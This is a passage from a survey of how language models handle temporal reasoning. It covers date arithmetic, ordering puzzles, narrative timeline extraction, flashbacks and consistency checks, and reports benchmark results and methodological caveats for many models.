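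The limit was 8,192 tokens per answer. With sixteen events, DeepSeek-R1 exceeded it on 74 of 200 questions, compared with at most 18 at any other level. Of the 126 questions it finished, it got 125 right and passed the step check on 121. Its fall to 60.5% was therefore due far more to the limit than to faulty inference. With a higher limit, it might still have missed some of the 74, since the questions that took longest may also have been the hardest. Theory and experiments on reachability both indicate that the necessary reasoning grows with the number of facts, so any fixed limit will eventually cut off a model that reasons correctly. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always finished, so the limit can't explain their errors.

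### Comparing stated dates

The puzzles in TRACE contain only relative times, and dates should make the inference easier. *ChronoSense* (Islakoglu and Kalo, 2025) tested seven models from 2023 and 2024 on the simplest case. Each question gives the start and end years of two events and asks whether one of Allen's relations holds between them, for instance whether the first event ended before the second began.

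GPT-4o, the best of them, got 87% right with no worked examples and 95% with three. "Before" and "after" were among its easiest relations, at over 90%, but it got only 69% on "equals". One of its errors on that relation came from treating the lack of exact dates as a problem, although the question was only about years.

Islakoglu and Kalo took their events from Wikidata, so the models might have known some of them already. When they replaced the names with "Event A" and "Event B", GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87% to 78%. That is consistent with the Chelsea example, though the prompt included the years in both conditions. Surprisingly, telling GPT-4o to think step by step lowered its accuracy even more, from 87% to 65%. A token limit may again be part of the cause, because Islakoglu and Kalo cut off these answers after 512 tokens and acknowledge that this may have removed some correct ones.

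*Test of Time* is older, and its results are now dated. It tested Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were among the strongest models of early 2024. The benchmark separates ordering from date arithmetic. The ordering part has 2,800 questions about invented facts. Each fact gives the years during which one entity had some relation to another. A model might have to find who held a role in 1932, who came immediately before entity E59, or how long a relation lasted. The models gave the start or end year of a single fact correctly about 90% of the time. They correctly named the entity immediately before or after another just over half the time, and put a set of entities in chronological order only 24% to 36% of the time.

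Fatemi and colleagues varied how the facts connect the entities. GPT-4 got 92% right on anonymised extracts from Wikidata but only 40% on complete graphs, in which every entity is linked to every other. They conclude that the structure itself matters, but the number of facts could explain most of the difference. The Wikidata extracts contained 25 facts on average and the complete graphs 620, and ranking the seven kinds of graph from fewest facts to most gives almost the same order as ranking them from GPT-4's highest accuracy to its lowest.

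The order of the facts in the prompt also made a difference, and this bears more directly on timelines. Fatemi and colleagues presented the same facts shuffled or sorted in several ways:

| Order of the facts | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 45.7% | 60.7% | 63.0% |
| By start time, then relation | 47.7% | 60.5% | 64.6% |
| By relation, then start time | 54.3% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
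| By target entity, then start time | 73.6% | 62.6% | 75.0% |

Putting the facts in chronological order, as a timeline does, hardly helped. Grouping related facts, then sorting each group by date, helped more, and it helped Claude 3 Sonnet enormously. A likely reason is that each question concerns one entity or relation, and a purely chronological list scatters the relevant facts among the others. This isn't strong evidence against timelines for stories, because every fact here already had its dates, so sorting saved the models little inference. But it suggests that a long timeline would be more useful if a model could also look up the entries for one person.

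### Longer lists of dated events

*Benchmarking the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason About Event Sets* (Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues, 2024) varies the length of the list, using generated sets of 5 to 100 household events, such as Mary watching a film in the living room at 08:01 on 29 September 2023. The 2,200 questions ask who did something, whether it happened, how often, or when it last happened. Half rely on explicit dates. Most of the rest use expressions such as "yesterday" and "last month", which the model has to convert to dates using the current date in the prompt.

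The four models, all from early 2024, averaged 84% on questions with explicit dates and 58% on questions without them. When the number of events rose from 5 to 100, accuracy fell by 10 to 18 percentage points on the explicit questions and by 29 to 39 on the others. A longer list and the lack of an explicit date seem to compound each other's difficulty. A model can find an explicit date in a list mainly by matching text, but it has to convert "last month" into a range of dates before it can check the events against it. That conversion is partly interpretation, so this test isolates inference less well than the others.

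Kenneweg and colleagues gave the models the same list of events either as English sentences or as JSON, a data format with a labelled field for each detail. Averaged over the four models, the best prompt scored 78% with sentences and 76% with JSON, so a formal notation didn't help when the sentences were already simple and dated.

In *TRAVELER* (2025), an extended version of the study, the same group added vague words such as "just" and "recently". They surveyed people on how well each word suits an event that happened a given time ago, and scored the models against those judgements. All four models did worst on these questions. The difficulty is in what the words mean, so better arithmetic or a longer chain of thought wouldn't necessarily help.

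### Working out a duration

A duration requires a calculation as well as the right dates. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) includes a question about the number of days between 25 February and 10 March 2024. The steps are:

1. 2024 is a leap year, so February has 29 days.
2. From 25 to 29 February is 4 days.
3. From 29 February to 10 March is 10 days.
4. The total is 4 + 10 = 14 days.

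A model that leaves out the leap day gets 13, and one that counts both the first and the last date gets 15. Both answers look plausible, but each is off by one day. Being off by exactly one day was the most common error on the duration questions in *Test of Time*, accounting for about 21% of GPT-4's wrong answers and 25% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's. Fatemi and colleagues also found frequent leap-year mistakes in questions that span several years.

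The models also often counted in the wrong direction. From 11 February to 11 October is eight months, but they sometimes answered four, which is the time from October to the following February. The same error would make Mira's studio rental, from March to August, seven months long instead of five. The models made this error especially often in questions that required counting back in time, such as working out someone's age from today's date.

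The three models got only 13.5% to 16% of the duration questions right. Many of these involve more than one calculation. One gives the birth dates of Stella (16 December 1999) and William (3 October 2000) and asks how many days old Stella was when William was 400 days old. The births are 292 days apart, so she was 692 days old. A model that doesn't count 2000 as a leap year will get 691.

When finding a duration only required subtracting one year from another, versions of GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro got 80% and 85% right in the ordering part of the benchmark. Those models could usually subtract, so their trouble with days came mainly from the irregular calendar and the number of steps.

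Writing out the steps helped with this kind of problem. Islakoglu and Kalo gave models the start year and duration of an event and asked whether it ended in a particular year. GPT-4o's score rose from 55%, barely above guessing, to 98% when it could reason step by step. Its average over all three kinds of arithmetic question in *ChronoSense* rose from 55% to 99%, but part of that gain came from answering in the expected format. Without written steps, it scored only 13% on questions about recurring events because many of its replies were neither "true" nor "false".

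Answer format still affects recent results. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (November 2026) describes a rerun of *Test of Time* on seven models, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 67% and GPT-5-nano 32%. The official scoring program marks an answer wrong if it can't read the format, so these scores mix formatting errors with reasoning errors. Both models are small and inexpensive, so their scores don't show what the leading models of late 2026 can do.

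The same researchers built a test of clock and calendar arithmetic that scores format and correctness separately. It includes awkward cases such as the minute after 1:59 on the night the clocks go forward, which is 3:00. GPT-5-nano got 77% right on computer-generated questions and 73% on questions in more natural language. For Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, clearer instructions raised the share of readable answers on the computer-generated questions from 75% to 98%, but the share of correct answers fell from 41% to 36%.

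The researchers also fine-tuned several open models on 60,011 computer-generated examples. These models then correctly answered 75% to 87% of new questions from the same generator. The models with usable results on both sets correctly answered only 37% to 45% of the questions in more natural language. The two sets may contain different mixes of tasks, but such a large gap suggests that the models had learned to do the calculations mainly in the wording they were trained on.

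## Tests that rebuild the full timeline of a narrative

In a story, a model has to find the relations between events before it can combine those relations. The clues are tenses, connecting words and general knowledge about how long things take. Researchers call this task temporal relation extraction. To test it, they mark the events in a text, ask a model how the events relate, and compare its answers with human annotators' labels. A wrong answer can come from misreading the text or from faulty inference, so the cause of a failure is harder to identify than in the puzzles.

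The first tests of chatbots asked about one pair of events at a time. *Zero-shot Temporal Relation Extraction with ChatGPT* (Yuan, Xie and Ananiadou, 2023) tested the early ChatGPT on three collections of news articles. The best prompt asked a yes-or-no question about each possible relation in turn. It scored an F1 of 52 out of 100 on MATRES, which pairs events from the same or neighbouring sentences, and 24 on TDDMan, which pairs events far apart. These F1 scores pool all the labels, so common relations dominate them. The best small models trained on annotated event pairs reached 88 and 56. Another prompt asked ChatGPT to list every event that happened before a given one. On TDDMan it often replied with stray words from the article, and it scored 0.5.

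That model is long obsolete, but the datasets have a limitation that still matters. Eirew, Bar and Dagan (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, calculate that the annotators of MATRES labelled only 21% of the possible event pairs. A score on such a sample doesn't show whether a model could rebuild a whole timeline.

### All thirteen relations for every pair

Sakhawat and colleagues wrote 360 passages to test whether models can rebuild the full timeline of a narrative. The passages run from 130 to 1,279 words and include personal narratives set in Bangladesh, engineering timelines, and literary pieces with flashbacks. They contain 101,880 pairs of events in total, each labelled with one of Allen's thirteen relations.

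In October 2026 the researchers gave five inexpensive models the passages, a list of each passage's events, and definitions of the relations. Each model had to fill in a square matrix with one row and one column per event, so a passage with 17 events needed 17 rows of 17 symbols. Each pair of events appears twice, for example as "course overlaps rental" and as "rental overlapped by course", so the researchers could check one answer against the other. They scored only the half of the matrix above the diagonal. They fixed the prompt, the scoring program and seven hypotheses before querying any model, but no outside party held a record of them.

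| | Macro-F1 | Accuracy | Share of pairs answered | Accuracy on answered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.270 | 0.452 | 0.600 | 0.753 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.215 | 0.350 | 0.481 | 0.728 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 0.128 | 0.328 | 0.577 | 0.569 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 0.119 | 0.202 | 0.345 | 0.585 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.049 |
| Always "before" | 0.058 | 0.607 | 1.000 | 0.607 |

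DeepSeek had the best macro-F1, but even it was less accurate than a baseline that always answers "before". This is mainly because it gave no usable answer for 40% of the pairs, and each of those counts as wrong. On the pairs it answered, it was right 75% of the time, while the baseline would have been right 59% of the time on the same pairs. GPT-6-Luna also beat the baseline on the pairs it answered, but Gemini and Qwen did not. The rest of the analysis leaves out Mistral because it produced so little usable output.

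### Rows with one symbol too many

Most of the missing answers come from rows with the wrong number of symbols. The scoring program rejects such rows entirely because it can't match their symbols to events. DeepSeek got the length wrong in 18% of its rows and Qwen in 42%. More than three quarters of DeepSeek's faulty rows were off by a single symbol.

The required output grows quickly with the number of events, and a passage with 78 events requires 6,084 symbols. DeepSeek, GPT-6-Luna and Gemini each answered at least 97% of the pairs on passages with 8 to 15 events, but on passages with more than 40, DeepSeek answered 34% and GPT-6-Luna 10%. About 30% of DeepSeek's answers to these longest passages hit the output limit. Only 33 passages have more than 40 events, but they contain 39.5% of all the pairs, so they strongly affect the overall scores. On average, DeepSeek answered 85% of the pairs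 in a passage.

After seeing the results, Sakhawat and colleagues wrote a second program that recovers part of each faulty row. For example, where a row should have five symbols, the model might write six: a dash, "before" four times, and "meets".

1. Counting from the left gives the five columns as dash, before, before, before, before.
2. Counting from the right gives before, before, before, before, meets.
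3. The two readings agree on columns two, three and four, so the program keeps those answers wherever the extra symbol was.
4. They disagree on column five, so the program leaves it blank, unless the model gave a usable answer for the same pair in the other half of the matrix.

This raised DeepSeek's share of answered pairs from 0.600 to 0.836 and GPT-6-Luna's from 0.481 to 0.870. DeepSeek's accuracy rose to about 0.63, the same score as always answering "before". So most of the shortfall in accuracy came from the output format and the strict parsing of it.

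The recovery probably makes the models' scores slightly too high. It works best inside long runs of one symbol, where shifting the row by one place changes nothing, and in these passages such runs are likely to be mostly "before". That may be why accuracy rose so much while DeepSeek's macro-F1, which gives rare relations equal weight, rose only from 0.270 to 0.301. Recovering lost rows doesn't correct relations that the model answered incorrectly.

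### Overlaps and unstated endings

Models missed "overlaps" and its converse most often, and none scored above 0.07 F1 on either. DeepSeek scored 0.65 on "before", 0.56 on "after", and about 0.4 on "during" and "contains". Missing answers lower all of these scores, but they can't explain a difference this large. The estimates for "overlaps" and its converse are less precise because the two relations together make up only 2.5% of pairs.

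DeepSeek labelled 24% of the true overlaps as "before". Overlap and "before" differ in only one of the four endpoint comparisons, which is whether the earlier event ended before the later one started. Across all relations, the four models also got this comparison wrong more often than any other, in 68% to 74% of their mistaken answers. Writers tend to mention when something begins and leave the reader to judge when it ended. If a reader knows only that Mira started a course in January and rented a studio in March, they need to know how long courses usually last to decide whether the two overlapped.

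Models have similar trouble with news articles. Fan and Strube (2025), in *Consistent Discourse-level Temporal Relation Extraction Using Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama models on distant pairs of events. Their best model's most common error was to answer "includes" when the right label was "before", which it did 114 times. In these cases it correctly identified which event started first but wrongly predicted that this event lasted past the end of the other. It also did poorly on verbs such as "believe" and "seem", which describe states without clear limits.

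Unstated endings may also explain why events mentioned close together were no easier to place in time relative to each other. DeepSeek got 61% of pairs wrong when the events were in the same sentence or adjacent ones, and 51% when they were further apart. Fan and Strube found a similar pattern, with accuracy of 57% or less for events up to five sentences apart and at least 62% for events 6 to 17 sentences apart. Sakhawat and colleagues attribute the DeepSeek result partly to nearby events more often touching or overlapping in time.

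Some of these errors may be differences of opinion. The models were prompted to choose the most plausible relation when a passage didn't state one, and the annotators also had to give every pair exactly one label. Other datasets allow the label "vague", which accounts for about a third of the labels in NarrativeTime, a collection of news articles in which experts labelled every pair. Stories must contain many ambiguous pairs too. When the text doesn't make clear when an event ends, a model that answers "before" may have read it as well as an annotator who chose "overlaps".

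### Flashbacks

To find out how much flashbacks matter, Sakhawat and colleagues looked at pairs of events in which one ended before the other began. Two easy cues to the order of these events are the order in which the passage narrates them and the order in which the prompt lists them. These two orders usually match but sometimes differ, so the researchers could separate the cues. The table gives DeepSeek's results on the pairs it answered.

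| Cues that match the true order | Pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 34,447 | 0.909 |
| Only one | 3,970 | 0.92 |
| Neither | 8,412 | 0.739 |

GPT-6-Luna showed the same pattern, falling to 0.711 when both cues were misleading. On pairs narrated in reverse, about three quarters of these two models' errors put the events in narration order. In a regression that controlled for the distance between the sentences, the combination of misleading cues also mattered for DeepSeek, but its effect was not statistically clear for GPT-6-Luna.

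The high score with one misleading cue is weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because when a flashback reverses the narration but the list happens to be chronological, a model can answer correctly by following the list. Only the pairs with two misleading cues show whether a model can recognise a flashback from the wording alone. A model that simply followed the order of the text would get all of these wrong, so DeepSeek's 74% means that it usually understood the flashback. It still got about one in four of these pairs wrong, compared with one in eleven when both cues were right.

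Gemini's accuracy, by contrast, fell to 0.375 or lower whenever the list order was misleading, even if the passage narrated the two events in the right order. It seems to have relied more on positions in the list than on the story. When a model is given a list of events to sort, the order of the list is therefore likely to influence the answer.

Partial dates didn't visibly help. DeepSeek was right on 72% of answered pairs when both events were in sentences with some calendar expression, and on 75% when neither was. Nearly all of these expressions were partial dates, such as "on Tuesday", which rarely show which event came first on their own.

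News reports of accidents also tell events out of order, because they open with the outcome. One report first says that two people died, then that a car left the road and hit a tree, and finally that the driver had lost control while overtaking. In *Exhuming a Swedish Temporal Relation Dataset from the Past*, Johansson (2025) tested eight models on 904 pairs of events from 27 Swedish accident reports. Always answering "before" would give an accuracy of 0.426. GPT-4o scored 0.335 when it had to answer immediately and 0.508 when it could explain its reasoning first. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did best, at 0.691 and 0.684. o3-mini got the same number of pairs right as a simple decision-tree program from two decades earlier on the ten reports for which that program's answers survived.

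### Misreading or misreasoning

Sakhawat and colleagues argue that the models mainly fail to read relations from the text, and that combining relations is a much smaller problem. As evidence, they checked whether a model had the correct premises for each relation it got wrong. For events two or more sentences apart, the premises were correct in only 4.4% of DeepSeek's errors and at most 2.8% of the other models' errors. They had predicted that many of these errors would come with correct premises.

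Correct premises were available for 66% to 78% of the pairs that the models got right. They were missing mainly around the errors, so the low figures are not simply due to correct premises being rare overall.

However, this count includes unanswered pairs as errors. DeepSeek's coverage and accuracy imply that 73% of its errors were blanks, which are failures of neither reading nor reasoning. Blanks also tend to remove possible premises, since all the answers in a faulty row are lost. If none of the blanks had correct premises available, the share of errors with correct premises, counting only relations the model wrote down, could be as high as 15% for DeepSeek and lower for the others. That is higher than 4.4% but still a small minority.

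A more serious problem is that a model always contradicts itself when it gets a relation wrong but the premises that imply it right. Once it has written that the course overlaps the rental and that the rental came before the show, any answer except "course before show" conflicts with them. A model that rarely contradicts itself will therefore rarely make this kind of error, whatever causes its mistakes. DeepSeek's answers conflicted with what two of its other answers implied in only 0.9% of cases. It may have worked out one overall order of events and filled in the whole matrix from that. If bad reasoning led it to misplace an event, every relation that depended on the placement would be wrong, so these errors would not have correct premises.

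The check also uses only the relations between events, not their dates or durations. If a model dated Mira's course and studio rental correctly but concluded that they didn't overlap, the check would miss the inference error. The only other event, the show, came after both, which doesn't determine whether they overlapped, so the check would find no correct premises.

The errors cluster around particular events. In passages where DeepSeek made at least five errors, the event involved in the most errors accounted for 31% of them on average. If errors fell evenly on 17 events, each event would be involved in about 12%, although the worst event would exceed that by chance. So one misplaced event can produce many errors, but the clustering doesn't show whether the original mistake was in reading or reasoning.

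There are better reasons to suspect that the models misread the stories. Although Qwen contradicted itself in 21% of the cases checked, fewer than 2% of its errors came from combining correct relations wrongly. The hardest relations and the hardest narrative order both depend on how a story is worded. Strong models also usually solve TRACE's puzzles, which supply the relations directly, but those results come from other models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

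Some of the labels could be wrong. Sakhawat and colleagues haven't measured how often two annotators of their passages would agree. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa or a variant of it, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Eirew and colleagues list values of 0.84 for MATRES, whose annotators compared only the starts of events, and 0.56 to 0.64 for TimeBank-Dense, whose annotators also considered the ends. Agreement on thirteen relations could be lower still. DeepSeek and GPT-6-Luna agreed with each other (0.65) more than either agreed with the annotators (0.58 and 0.52), which could reflect mistaken labels or a bias the models share.

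The annotators made at least one systematic mistake. In 32 passages they recorded that A meets B, B meets C, and A meets C, which is impossible because B takes up some time between the end of A and the start of C. Correcting for this changes little: DeepSeek's macro-F1 rises from 0.270 to 0.290 without those passages, and merging "meets" into "before" gives 0.283. Disagreement over when an event ends, if the text doesn't say, is a bigger worry, because nobody knows how common it is and it would look just like misreading by the model.

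### Whole graphs and single pairs

The size of the matrix could also have made the models worse at reading. A model that has to settle 136 relations at once may give each less attention than it would give a single question. The results on passages with few events reduce this concern but don't remove it. With 8 to 15 events, almost every row was usable, and DeepSeek was still wrong on 18% of the pairs it answered. With more than 40 events, it was wrong on 31%. The number of events predicted the scores better than the number of words did, which could be because the output was larger or because the plots were more complicated.

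Eirew and colleagues compared the two ways of asking, using GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Their new dataset, OmniTemp, contains 30 news summaries, each with 15 to 18 main events. Three annotators labelled every pair of events in a summary as "before", "after", "equal" or "vague". They also tested the models on a version of NarrativeTime with six relations and 18 randomly chosen events per article. The table shows F1 scores out of 100.

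| Method | OmniTemp, GPT-4o | OmniTemp, DeepSeek-R1 | NarrativeTime, GPT-4o | NarrativeTime, DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair at a time | 67.2 | 78.4 | 49.3 | 57.9 |
| Whole graph, one attempt | 62.3 | 70.5 | 48.4 | 57.0 |
| Whole graph, full method | 73.6 | 79.2 | 58.4 | 64.1 |

Asking for the whole graph in a single attempt lowered scores by about one to eight points compared with asking about each pair separately. The full method more than made up for this. In the full method, the model outlines the timeline before labelling the pairs, repeats this five times, and the five graphs are combined into one consistent graph. On OmniTemp, this cost about $2 with GPT-4o and $3 with DeepSeek-R1, compared with $12 and $16 for the pairwise method. The pairwise method was run only once per question because of its cost, so the comparison doesn't show that whole graphs are inherently more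 accurate.

This output format avoids the failure that damaged the matrices. The prompt lists every pair, and the model writes a line for each that names both events, so an extra line can't shift the answers below it. Eirew and colleagues also reran the model when pairs were missing or the output was malformed, and split long documents into several requests. Their scores therefore mostly measure the quality of the relations, while the main scores of Sakhawat and colleagues also count the failures a user would see on a single attempt.

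Small changes to the instructions can have large effects. Meir and Bar (2025), in *Can LLMs Help Encoder Models Maintain Both High Accuracy and Consistency*, also asked GPT-4o for whole graphs and got F1 scores of only 3 to 10 on MATRES, whereas Eirew and colleagues got 59 from the same model in one attempt. This is probably because Meir and Bar told the model to leave out any relation that others imply. Such a graph can be correct and complete but still lack answers for many of the pairs that the annotators labeled. Unless a program first works out the implied relations, each of those pairs counts against the model.

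The cleanest comparison is in *Large Temporal Models* (Homburger and Bar, 2025), which fine-tuned one model and tested it both ways. Google's Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, scored 85.0 on MATRES when it labelled one pair at a time and 83.7 when it labelled all the pairs together. On OmniTemp it scored 82.9 and 78.5. Labelling one pair at a time is more accurate but needs a separate call for each pair, about 108 per OmniTemp document. The loss of one to four points from labelling all the pairs together is too small to explain why DeepSeek got a quarter of its answered pairs wrong, although the loss could be greater with thirteen relations and dozens of events.

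### Consistent networks that are wrong

Contradictory answers about a story suggest that a model doesn't understand it. Sakhawat and colleagues compared the two halves of each matrix and found that DeepSeek's answers clashed for 0.3% of pairs, GPT-6-Luna's for 6.4%, Gemini's for 21.3% and Qwen's for 37.6%. The models' macro-F1 scores follow the same order. Johansson also tested consistency, by swapping the two events in each question, which should turn the answer into its converse. For relations with a direction, such as "before", this happened 90% of the time for o3-mini but only 18% of the time for GPT-4o.

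Sakhawat and colleagues tested whether removing the contradictions would also remove errors. They used an exact solver to search for a consistent network that kept as many of the model's answers as possible. Accuracy over all pairs rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but nearly all of the gain came from pairs that the model had left blank, which the solver had to fill. On the pairs that the models had answered, accuracy changed by at most 2.5 points, and for DeepSeek by less than 0.1. Writing "before" in every blank worked better than the solver, giving DeepSeek an accuracy of 0.702 instead of 0.591.

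One reason is that a consistent network can describe the wrong story. "Rental before course, course before show, rental before show" contains no contradiction, but it is wrong about Mira. DeepSeek's errors were mostly like this. It answered every scored pair for 242 passages, and its answers formed consistent networks for 212 of them, so the solver had little to repair.

When a model's answers contradict each other, logic alone doesn't show which one to change. Suppose a model writes that the course overlaps the rental, the rental came before the show, and the show came before the course. Changing any one of these answers can restore consistency. The solver has no access to the story, so it makes the change that preserves the most other answers. If the model misplaced an event and got all but one of its relations to other events wrong, the solver may change the one that was right. Only 22%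 to 55% of the answers it changed went from wrong to right, depending on the model.

A solver can do better with information about which answers are doubtful. Eirew and colleagues used the five attempts as votes, so a relation that appeared in all five outweighed one that appeared in only two. Enforcing consistency on these votes improved F1 in all eight combinations of two models and four datasets, by 0.5 to 5.2 points over taking the most common label for each pair. The gains are modest, but they suggest that the solver in the matrix experiment needed information about confidence.

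Using a model's confidence to resolve contradictions can lower its score, though. Meir and Bar trained BERT, an older and smaller type of language model, to label one pair of events at a time. It reached an F1 of 80.3 on MATRES, but in 9 of the 20 test articles its answers formed loops, such as A before B, B before C and C before A. Deleting the least confident relation in each loop removed all the contradictions but lowered F1 to 74.7. When GPT-4o chose which relation to delete instead, F1 fell to 67.0. Deleting a wrong relation doesn't correct it, because the pair is left with no answer.

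Fan and Strube tried to train the model to make consistent predictions. After ordinary fine-tuning, they collected sets of three predictions that contradicted one another, explained each contradiction, and trained the model again on these explanations without revealing the right answers. For the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the share of consistent triples rose from 82.6% to 91.3%, while F1 fell from 55.8 to 55.3. The second round of training used the model's predictions on the test articles, so it isn't clear how much of the gain would carry over to new texts.

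They also report results on MAVEN-ERE, a large collection of annotated Wikipedia articles in which most of the labels are "before". A program that always answers "before", without reading anything, is 100% consistent and has an F1 of 84.8. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model, without fine-tuning, was 87.1% consistent and had an F1 of 76.3.

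## Tests that reword the question or contradict familiar event orders

A wrong answer about a story rarely shows why the model gave it. Experimenters can learn more by changing one thing at a time. Some keep the passage and reword the question so that the new correct answer follows from the old one. Others select passages where events happened in an unusual order and check whether accuracy falls.

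### Swapping "before" and "after"

Suppose someone asks a model whether Mira's course began before she rented the studio, then asks in a separate conversation about the same passage whether it began after. The model answers yes both times. The course began in January and she rented the studio in March, so the second answer is wrong. Either the model had no fixed order for the two events, or it had one and misapplied "before" or "after".

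Qiu and colleagues built 224 pairs of questions like these. After seeing a few worked examples, GPT-4 got both questions right in 67% of pairs. When it failed, it usually contradicted itself, giving the same answer to both questions in 27% of pairs and holding to a wrong order in only about 5%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rarely contradicted itself in the matrix experiment, but it wrote all its answers in one output and could keep them consistent.

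Some older models hardly responded to the wording. Without worked examples, LLaMA-2-7B gave the same answer to both questions in 99.85% of pairs. A model that always answers yes will contradict itself on every pair, so a rate that high probably reflects a fixed preference for one answer rather than confusion about time.

A model can also answer both questions in a pair correctly and still be counted as inconsistent. Qiu and colleagues made the pairs by swapping "before" and "after" in existing questions and reversing the answer. This works if the original answer was yes. But if it was no because the two events overlapped, the right answer to the swapped question may also be no.

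*Counterfactual-Consistency Prompting for Relative Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models* (Kim and Hwang, 2025) used the same pairs to test newer models and a possible remedy. With this remedy, the model writes the reversed question, answers it, and then answers the original question with the reversed one in context. The table shows the share of inconsistent pairs.

| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | With the reversed question |
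|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 57.6% | 50.0% | 32.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 39.7% | 31.3% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.6% | 29.0% | 19.6% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 17.4% | 8.0% |

Kim and Hwang define a pair as inconsistent if at least one answer is wrong, so these figures may include pairs where a model was wrong twice without contradicting itself.

The reversed question adds no facts, so the improvement suggests that the models had often extracted enough information from the passage to answer correctly. But the method also uses more computation. When GPT-4o simply reviewed and revised its own answer, its rate fell to 11.2%. That is only about seven more pairs than with reversed questions, and each figure comes from a single run.

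On TRACIE, a set of questions about events that a story implies but doesn't state, a chain of thought raised GPT-4o's rate from 27.0% to 32.4%, while reversed questions lowered it to 17.6%. On TimexNLI, which asks about the order of explicit time expressions, GPT-4o-mini scored 86% when it answered directly and 90% with either a chain of thought or reversed questions. Llama-3-8B gained six points from a chain of thought and nothing from reversed questions. Comparing dates is closer to arithmetic, where written steps usually help.

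Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Token Matters*, looked for the source of these contradictions inside the models. They studied attention heads, the units in each layer of a transformer that collect information from other positions in the text. They first used path patching, which copies a head's activity from a run on one prompt into a run on another to see whether the answer changes. A small subset of heads drove the answers. Some of these attended mainly to time words and others to markers of the text's structure. Adjusting how strongly the heads attended made the models more accurate. Some errors therefore seem to come from mishandling a word like "before" in the question, which can happen even if the model has read the story correctly.

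Recent models still give contradictory answers, at rates that depend on the model and the relation. In the matrices that Sakhawat and colleagues collected in October 2026, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite's two answers contradicted each other on 15% of the pairs related by "before" and 51% of those related by "finishes".

### Familiar orders, tense and narration order

People usually fall ill and then see a doctor. *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the reverse, in which someone sees a doctor and then becomes more seriously ill. A model that relies on the usual order will get this one wrong.

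To measure this, they counted patterns in the training portions of TORQUE and MATRES, then selected test questions whose right answers went against the patterns. For each possible relation $r$ between two events, they calculated

$$\text{score}(r) = \frac{N_r}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of times the two events appear together and $N_r$ is the number of those times that they have relation $r$. In TORQUE, the score for killing before arresting is 0.69. A report of a prisoner whom someone killed after his arrest would go against that pattern. It would count as a conflict if the score for its own relation was far enough below that relation's overall frequency.

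They applied the same formula to narration order, grammatical links and tense. In MATRES, for example, an event in the past tense happens before one in the base form of the verb 70% of the time. In one sentence that breaks the pattern, an official "told" something to ambassadors who had come "to offer" condolences, and the offer happened first.

The table shows F1 scores on MATRES for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, and RoBERTa, a smaller model that the researchers fine-tuned on the dataset.

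| Pattern | GPT-3.5, conflict | GPT-3.5, no conflict | RoBERTa, conflict | RoBERTa, no conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar event order | 54.7 | 56.8 | 59.7 | 75.7 |
| Tense | 36.7 | 60.3 | 54.8 | 72.8 |
| Grammatical link | 28.6 | 57.7 | 58.5 | 70.0 |
| Narration order | 2.6 | 85.8 | 59.2 | 76.8 |

Despite the paper's title, familiar event order made almost no difference to GPT-3.5. Narration order made a very large difference, and the model scored about the same as a program that always assumes events happened in the order of the text. ChatGPT, by contrast, scored 38 on the same conflict questions, close to its overall score of 40. RoBERTa, unlike GPT-3.5, lost 16 points on unfamiliar event orders, probably because it had learned the familiar ones from its training articles.

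Selecting passages gives weaker evidence than editing them, because the two groups contain different sentences and a different mix of right answers. If most questions name the events in the order of the text, "before" will usually be right in the group without conflicts and never right in the other. A model that tends to answer "before" would then show the same gap even if narration order had no effect on its answers.

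Qiu and colleagues wrote two versions of 100 short event sequences, one in chronological order and one reversed, and compared the probabilities several models gave them. The probabilities only slightly favored the chronological versions, and they barely favored either version in a second set, where "before" or "after" made the order explicit. But one reversed version reads, "Mary got the job. She was very stressed about it." Most readers would think the stress came after she got the job, when in the original it came first, so the edit seems to have changed the order of events as well as the wording.

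Only 56% of event pairs in the articles they checked appeared in chronological order, so the order of mention was a weak guide to the order of events. In the passages by Sakhawat and colleagues, about 75% of the non-overlapping pairs are in order.

Newer models handle reversed narration much better than GPT-3.5 did, although DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was still less accurate on flashbacks. *Burn After Reading* (2025) describes a similar but milder preference for chronological order in models that process images. Given a sequence of pictures, these models judged statements with "before", which mention events in the order they happened, more accurately than statements with "after".

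### Why test designers invent names

Invented names stop a model from answering from memory, as Gemini Advanced seems to have done with Chelsea's coaches. In an example from Fang and colleagues, a text states that Yaccarino succeeded Elon Musk as chief executive of Twitter. If a test designer replaces "Yaccarino" with a random name and the model still answers "Yaccarino", it is relying on what it learned in training.

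A model can remember events so well that a reading test doesn't measure its reading. In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, GPT-5 at medium or high reasoning effort perfectly ordered events it knew from training, whatever the length of the list and with no passage to read. *Does Time Have Its Place?* (2025) identifies attention heads that carry information tied to particular years and suggests that models treat a name together with a year as a single item, which may explain how they recall such facts. A model would have no such item to retrieve for an invented name. Xiong and colleagues also use changed names in their training stories.

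But changing names doesn't remove familiar event orders. A model that has never read about Mira could still guess that she rented the studio before giving it up. Fang and colleagues point out that events can't be swapped the way names can, because replacing "see" with "play" in the sentence about the doctor would change its meaning. A designer can replace events with labels such as "Event A", but then the model no longer has to interpret a story. The alternative is to write stories in which the familiar order is wrong.

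### Date formats and tokens

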